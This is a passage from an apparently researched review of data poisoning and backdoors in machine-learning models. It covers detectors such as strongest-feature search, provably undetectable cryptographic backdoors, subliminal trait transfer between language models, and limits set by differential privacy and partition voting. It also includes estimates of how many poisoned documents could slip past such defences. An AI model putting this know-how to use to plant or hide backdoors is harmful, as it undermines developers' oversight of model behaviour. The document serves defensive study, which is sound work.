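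$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ is a kind of influence, the typical effect of training example $i$ on the output for $z$. The strength of a group $G$ among $n$ training examples is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z \in G}\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i}\right)$$

A group is strong if its members influence one another much more than outsiders influence them. If the assumption holds by a large enough margin and the weights are accurate enough, the strongest group of size $p$ is exactly the set of examples that carry the trigger.

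Finding that group exactly takes too long, as a commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start from a random group and keep swapping members for non-members as long as this makes the group stronger. They repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, score each example by how often it ends up in a group, and remove the highest-scoring 10% of the training set.

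The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 networks trained for each attack to estimate the weights. The table gives accuracy on test images with the trigger, so a low figure means the attack works. Self-paced learning, a rival method, assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones.

| Attack | Poison fraction | No defence | Strongest feature | Self-paced learning | Spectral signatures |
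|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| 2. Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% | 13.6% |
| 3. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 49.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| 4. Wrong labels | 5% | 10.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% | 13.3% |
| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| 7. Clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 71.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
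| 8. Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% |

The strongest-feature method is the only one that worked against all eight attacks. Self-paced learning did slightly better against the first six but much worse against the last, presumably because its assumption failed there. The strongest-feature method removed so many images that clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It would remove a tenth of the images even from an unpoisoned dataset, since some feature is always the strongest.

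The assumption at first failed for the second attack, which poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. A random half of the set contains about 1,250 of them. The network had already learned the trigger from these, so one more poisoned image made almost no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The same effect hides a group of similar emails from a leave-one-out score. The strength measure's ranking accuracy was only 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. It rose to 99.3% when Khaddaj and colleagues trained new networks on random subsets of 30% of the data.

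The researchers could see the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender does not know this, and would have to try several subset sizes without any direct way to tell which one worked. Each new size means training tens of thousands more networks, which rules the method out for large language models.

Very small groups raise another difficulty, which the tests don't cover because poison made up at least 1.5% of the data. If 50 poisoned images are enough for an attack, each must have a large effect, which should help the method. But a rare natural subtype, such as an unusual breed, may also appear in only 50 images, and each of those can have a large effect too. The method may also miss targeted poison without a trigger, if the poisoned images influence the attacker's one target much more than they influence each other.

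### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

An attacker who controls training can make a backdoor provably hard to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

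A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) They prove two main results:

| | Bank can only query the model | Bank can inspect all the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | networks with one hidden layer of random features |
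| Hardness assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard, or, for another type of unit, a problem called sparse PCA |

The first result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model contains a signature checker alongside the ordinary classifier. The checker determines the output only if one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. The bank could query the model for years without finding a valid signature. Such signatures exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Someone who read the model's code might still notice the checker, because this construction does not hide it.

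The second result hides the backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. It applies to classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a bell-shaped distribution, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest company draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the predicted label.

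An efficient test that could distinguish the two distributions would also solve lattice problems that newer encryption methods rely on and that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE therefore cannot find this backdoor unless they also break that encryption. For an input of $d$ numbers, the company needs to change only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. With 10,000 numbers and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, that is about ten, ignoring constants. One weakness is that anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it.

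Neither result is about poisoned data. In the second, the company runs the prescribed algorithm on the bank's own training set and tampers only with the random numbers, which an outsider who publishes web pages cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing spectral signatures. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but spectral methods have since missed a good deal of ordinary poison, so the guess now offers little reassurance.

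The second result also covers only networks whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights. Developers normally train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the planted pattern would survive that. They do show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which lets the signature backdoor survive further training.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues more directly that poisoning cannot achieve the same secrecy. Let $V$ be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and suppose the attacker can get $V$ into the model only through the labels of $m$ examples. Training on those examples is then a way of learning $V$, so a defender with $m$ labelled examples of his own can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers as well as the attacker's. If the attacker's method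 misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

Poisoning can therefore plant a rule only if the rule can be learned from examples, in which case a defender can learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using an easy rule and a hard one, each dependent on a secret key. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together for the easy rule, while both stayed at chance for the hard one.

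However, the proof requires the defender to have labelled examples, which are hard to get. If 250 documents out of 260 million contain a trigger, finding them is most of the problem. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists. And it assumes that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the triggers the attacker will use later, which excludes poison that the attacker has optimised for some other effect.

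### Behaviour that the training data does not show

Optimised poison can teach a model something that appears nowhere in its training data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) call this indirect poisoning in *Winter Soldier*, and developed it so that the owner of a dataset can prove that someone trained a model on the data. They wanted a model to respond to a secret prompt with a secret answer, without putting either into the data. The planted texts push the weights in roughly the direction that training on the secret itself would, an approach similar to Geiping and colleagues' attack on image classifiers.

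Bouaziz and colleagues planted secrets in models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch, by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In one test, a model trained on 5 billion tokens learned its secrets when 0.003% of them, or about 150,000 tokens, were poisoned. That is about a third of the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant gibberish.

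Bouaziz and colleagues used a looser test of success than those experiments did, though. They checked whether the secret answer was among the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. This happens by chance only about once in 2,500 tries, so it is good evidence that the model was trained on the data, but the model may not actually output the answer.

The poison was also easy to find. It was a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier marked every planted text as low quality. A developer who filters for quality might stop this attack without knowing about it. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would also remove the texts, but they report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for readable text unless the figure is a logarithm. They expect that others could make the texts less conspicuous.

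*Subliminal learning* passes behaviour from one model to another through text that looks ordinary. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and reports that the effect persists even after all references to the trait are removed.

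Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because two copies of a model share many meaningless internal connections, such as one between owls and certain numbers. Numbers that mean nothing to a reader would then still carry information from one copy to the other.

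This is not yet evidence that a handful of examples can pass on a trait, because the student's whole fine-tuning set came from the teacher. The team itself also regards traits such as favourite animals as simplistic, according to Nature Asia. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says that students only sometimes inherit the trait, and its title attributes the effect to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites work in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

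These numbers contain nothing that a text filter could detect, so *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested filters based on influence. The tests used three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three favourite animals for each. The filters scored every number sequence, and every token, by how much it seemed to make the student model more likely to name the animal.

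Scoring worked best on a 3-billion-parameter model with a preference for dogs. Training on the highest-scoring 30% of sequences or the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced the full preference, and removing them weakened it considerably. The same method worked much less well for elephants on the same model. On the largest model, scores for whole sequences were useless for two of the three animals. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences.

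The selected 30% is the closest thing to a small subset in this work, but it is large by the standards of poisoning. The remaining 70%, which also came from the teacher, was discarded for the test. The selected sequences were not mixed with clean data, so the result doesn't show whether they would still work in a large mixed dataset. Using the filters also requires knowing which animal to ask about, and a developer who doesn't suspect a preference for dogs would have no reason to check for it.

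*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poison based on subliminal learning can survive filtering and even rewriting of the data, and recommends examining the model as well. The model may be a better place to look, because a trait spread thinly over thousands of number sequences may be much more concentrated there. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's internal activity carried nearly all of the effect, and that students developed a closely matching one.

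### How much the defender's knowledge helps

A natural reply to all this is that a detector doesn't have to beat every possible attack, and that few defenders know nothing about their data. The indistinguishability argument does depend on that ignorance. In the example of the white square, the developer can look up where the 100 photographs came from. Suppose they all came from one new account, and that this is 50 times as likely if somebody planted them. The odds of an attack then rise from 1 to 100 to 1 to 2, which is high enough to justify leaving the photographs out. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others.)

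People also know things about the world that a dataset doesn't contain. A reviewer can see at once that antlers, unlike white squares, belong to deer. If a detector reduced 50,000 photographs to the 20 strongest patterns, a reviewer could judge each one in a few minutes. The reviewer wouldn't need to decide whether the square was planted, because a network shouldn't rely on it either way.

A natural trigger, such as a hat, is harder to spot than an artificial one, but it is more likely to be set off by accident. People in hats appear in the test set and in ordinary use, and the network's mistakes on them may reveal the attack. An artificial trigger avoids this risk because it never occurs by accident. Accidental triggering helps defenders of image classifiers more than defenders of language models. When Hu and colleagues poisoned agents, triggers that could occur in a normal request worked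 far better than rare strings, and an agent that misbehaves only occasionally may escape notice for a long time.

The reply is weakest when the planted examples are few and the dataset is vast. The developer of a large language model knows something about web text in general but almost nothing about any particular 250 documents among 260 million. A reviewer who finds an odd phrase in 250 of them often can't tell whether it is a trigger, a product name or a forum joke. Natural exceptions are also most common among rare patterns like these.

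A defender usually can't check whether a method's assumption holds for the data at hand, which also limits the use of knowing that the method works against common attacks. The failure with 5% poison produced a bad ranking but no error message. A developer can test a detector by planting a harmless backdoor, but success shows only that the detector finds backdoors of that kind.

Knowing the data doesn't help against the cryptographic backdoors, because the data are clean. The bank would have to know how the company trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers that the bank supplies or can verify. That works if the bank only rents computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to choose the method. For subliminal learning, it is most useful to know which model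 generated the training data. Developers who know this can avoid fine-tuning a model on the output of a related model that they don't trust, but those who collect text from the web often can't tell which model generated it.

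## Limiting what a few examples can do to a model

A developer who can't tell planted examples from natural ones can still limit how much a small number of examples affects the model. Two methods do this with mathematical guarantees. Differential privacy adds noise to training so that no single example has much effect. Partition voting trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Neither method distinguishes poisoned examples from genuine ones, so both also limit what a model can learn from rare, genuine examples.

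### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect personal data. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $O$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

For instance, $O$ could be the set of all networks that label a certain email "legitimate". The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions and is usually tiny, so the calculations below omit it.

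The definition limits the memorisation score, which compares the same two probabilities. The score can be at most $(e^\varepsilon - 1)/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$, or 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A strange email could not have a score of 0.90 under such training.

The limit is much weaker for groups of examples. Each example an attacker adds can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^\varepsilon$, so $k$ examples can multiply it by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a network trained on clean data would make the attacker's chosen error 1% of the time, the limit allows one added example to raise that rate to about 1.1%, and 40 to raise it to about 55%.

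| Poisoned examples | Largest possible factor | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 25 | 12 | 12% |
| 50 | 148 | no useful limit |
| 250 | about $7 \times 10^{10}$ | no useful limit |

To hold 250 poisoned examples to a factor of 2.7, the developer would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004.

The usual way to train a network privately changes each gradient step:

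1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and adjust the weights with the result.

The second step is called clipping. If $C$ is ten times the length of an ordinary gradient, an unusual example that would have affected the model as much as ninety-nine ordinary ones counts for only ten. The noise then hides most of its remaining effect. Adding more noise makes $\varepsilon$ smaller, and training for more steps makes it larger.

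### Using a private model as a detector

A network that cannot memorise an outlier should still have a high loss on it after training. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, used this to look for poisoned examples. They trained a network on MNIST with clipping and noise, then ranked the training images by their loss. The poisoned images had a small mark in one corner and were labelled as the next digit up.

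The detection score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the average share of flagged images that are poisoned as the developer flags more and more of them. Random guessing would score 0.5, 1 and 5 in the three rows.

| Poison count, of 60,000 | Ordinary training: detection score | Ordinary training: attack success rate | Clipping only: detection score | Clipping only: attack success rate | Clipping and noise: detection score | Clipping and noise: attack success rate |
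|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 73.0 | 47.9% | 91.2 | 0.23% | 92.2 | 0.25% |
| 600 | 27.0 | 97.1% | 92.1 | 0.35% | 94.9 | 0.28% |
| 3,000 | 14.9 | 98.1% | 95.3 | 0.30% | 95.3 | 0.39% |

The modified training both exposed the poison and stopped the attack, but it reduced clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from clipping, which gives no privacy guarantee without noise. Even with a guarantee at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the group rule would allow 300 poisoned images to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{30}$, so differential privacy doesn't explain this result. Clipping presumably worked because it removed the extra influence that poorly fitted examples have on training, so the far more numerous clean images outweighed the poisoned ones. Du and colleagues tested only one trigger, and a more conspicuous one might need less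 influence to work.

They also prove a lower limit on the gap in loss between outliers and normal data. The limit falls as the number of outliers $c$ rises, through a term $e^{c\varepsilon}$, so more outliers require a smaller $\varepsilon$. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, it guarantees a gap only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0015, so it is more useful as an explanation of the trend than as a guarantee.

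In another experiment, they mixed pictures of letters into the digits and trained a network to reconstruct its input. With 60 letters among 60,000 images, ordinary training gave a detection score of 99.9, and heavy noise lowered it to 90.2. With 6,000 letters, the same noise raised the score from 72.2 to 97.1. The best amount of noise thus depends on how much poison there is, which the developer doesn't know.

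### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the effect of poison without adding noise. They split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each, and output the label that gets the most votes. A fixed function of each example's content assigns it to a part, so adding an example doesn't move the others. One poisoned example can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

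If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result withstands about

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

added or removed examples. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for "spam". Each poisoned example can at worst turn a "spam" vote into a "legitimate" one, which narrows the gap by two. After 200 such changes the vote is tied at 500, so the guarantee covers about 200 poisoned examples and not 250. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

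The guarantee assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different part and flips a model that had voted for "spam". If 250 poisoned examples landed in random parts, they would reach only about 221 models, of which about 155 would have voted "spam". Even if all 155 switched, "spam" would still win by about 545 to 455. An attacker who knows how the developer assigns examples to parts can do better than chance.

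With $k$ parts, the guarantee can never exceed about $k/2$. More parts raise this ceiling but leave less data for each model:

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
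| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certain to get the correct label. On MNIST, 20 images are enough to train a model that is right half the time, and the vote corrects most of its errors. CIFAR-10 is much harder. With 50 parts, the vote is more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the networks Tran and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, and the guarantee covers only nine changes.

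The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version withstood 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89.0%.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the original guarantee by using each example to train several models. If Wang and colleagues' Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, better voting schemes may not improve the guarantee much further.

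*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also covers triggers that would fool a clean model, as long as they change the input only slightly. Its defense does this by adding random noise to the input when the model is used.

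The same paper gives guarantees for a vote among models all trained privately on the full dataset, each with different noise. The group rule shows roughly how this works. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, there are two labels, and 95% of the models choose the right one. To win the vote, the attacker has to raise the wrong label's share from 5% to more than 50%, a factor of ten. Since $e^{2.3}$ is about 10, the attacker needs at least 24 poisoned examples. The developer has to train many models to estimate the 95%. The paper's experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

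### The cost to rare examples

Suppose a training set has five photographs of hairless cats, and the developer splits it into 1,000 parts and trains a model on each. At most five models are trained on a hairless cat, and the rest must classify hairless cats based on ordinary ones. Five models have little effect on the vote, whether their photographs are rare or poisoned, so voting loses the accuracy that a network gains by memorising rare examples.

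Private training has a similar drawback. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that it lowered accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. For example, a network that classified faces by gender was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. They attribute this to clipping and noise. A small group of examples can affect the weights only through strong gradients, which clipping limits.

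Private training weakens language models' recall of facts. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained privately from the start. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. The gap was much smaller on SIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations (46.2% against 49.3%), partly because guessing already earns about a third of the points. The two models also differ in more than privacy, but private training should most affect facts that appear in only a few documents.

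Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested this more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which were newer than the model's original training data. They then had the model write articles on those topics and measured the share of correct claims.

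| Model | Correct claims on AI topics |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private fine-tuning, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% |
| Private fine-tuning, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% |

Private training kept the model from learning most or all of what it would otherwise have learned. The difference between ordinary training and private training at $\varepsilon = 16$ was not statistically significant on these topics, although it was on a larger set of science articles. Where the private models had failed to learn something, they wrote false claims rather than leaving it out.

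Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and under stricter privacy it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. This is a problem for a defence against poisoning, because the model loses a genuine fact that appears in one document but is much more likely to learn a trigger that appears in 250.

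### What large models can afford

VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fill about 410 such sequences, so the group rule allows a factor of $e^{820}$. When VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the rest, while all the non-private Gemma models they compared it with reproduced some. But this test only measures copying, so it doesn't show whether many documents could together teach the model a response.

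A rough calculation from the published training settings suggests that the noise might not hide 250 documents. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, so it saw every sequence about four times. The 410 poisoned sequences would therefore push the weights about 1,700 times. If every push had the full clipped length $C$ and the same direction, the pushes would total $1{,}700\,C$. The noise in that direction is typically $0.61\,C$ per step, but it partly cancels out and totals only about $194\,C$ over the run. A single sequence's four pushes would be too small to stand out from this noise, but the group's combined push could be almost nine times as large. Real gradients don't all point the same way, so this is an upper limit, and only an experiment could show whether the attack would work.

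*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies a different kind of poisoning, which makes a model reveal other people's training data. It reports that private training did not stop this attack when the noise was low enough to keep the model useful.

Private pretraining also requires much more computation. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that computing a separate gradient for each example takes far more memory and time than ordinary training. VaultGemma, which was trained on 2,048 chips, also needed enormous batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradients. Its training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates the extra computation that privacy requires, because developers often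 train small models for longer than the rule suggests. VaultGemma was about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

Voting is more practical, at least for fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training and deploying all 500 copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The larger drawback was slow answers, which took 150 seconds each instead of 0.3 when the copies ran one after another. Running them in parallel would remove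 the delay but require far more hardware.

Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between a guarantee that the text stays the same and a weaker one that it doesn't turn into a particular harmful text. With 20 parts and another model of 1 billion parameters, the basic vote guaranteed that on average the first 6.1 tokens would stay the same against one changed example, and the first 0.5 against nine. The weaker guarantee held for about 21 tokens against one changed example and about 9 against nine.

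Votes may work better in practice than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. The attack's success rate was between 1% and 49% against single models and at most 6% against a vote of 20 models. But each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model, so the shorter training may explain part of the improvement.

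These votes protect only against poison in the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every copy and could determine the vote. To prevent this, the developer would have to pretrain each model separately on its own part of the data. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens per model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion.

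Splitting the data into five parts would be more realistic. Each part would have 52 billion tokens, enough to train a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The formal guarantee would cover at most two poisoned documents, but in practice 250 documents spread at random would leave each model with about 50, half the number that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. To get about 250 documents into every part, an attacker would have to plant around 1,250.
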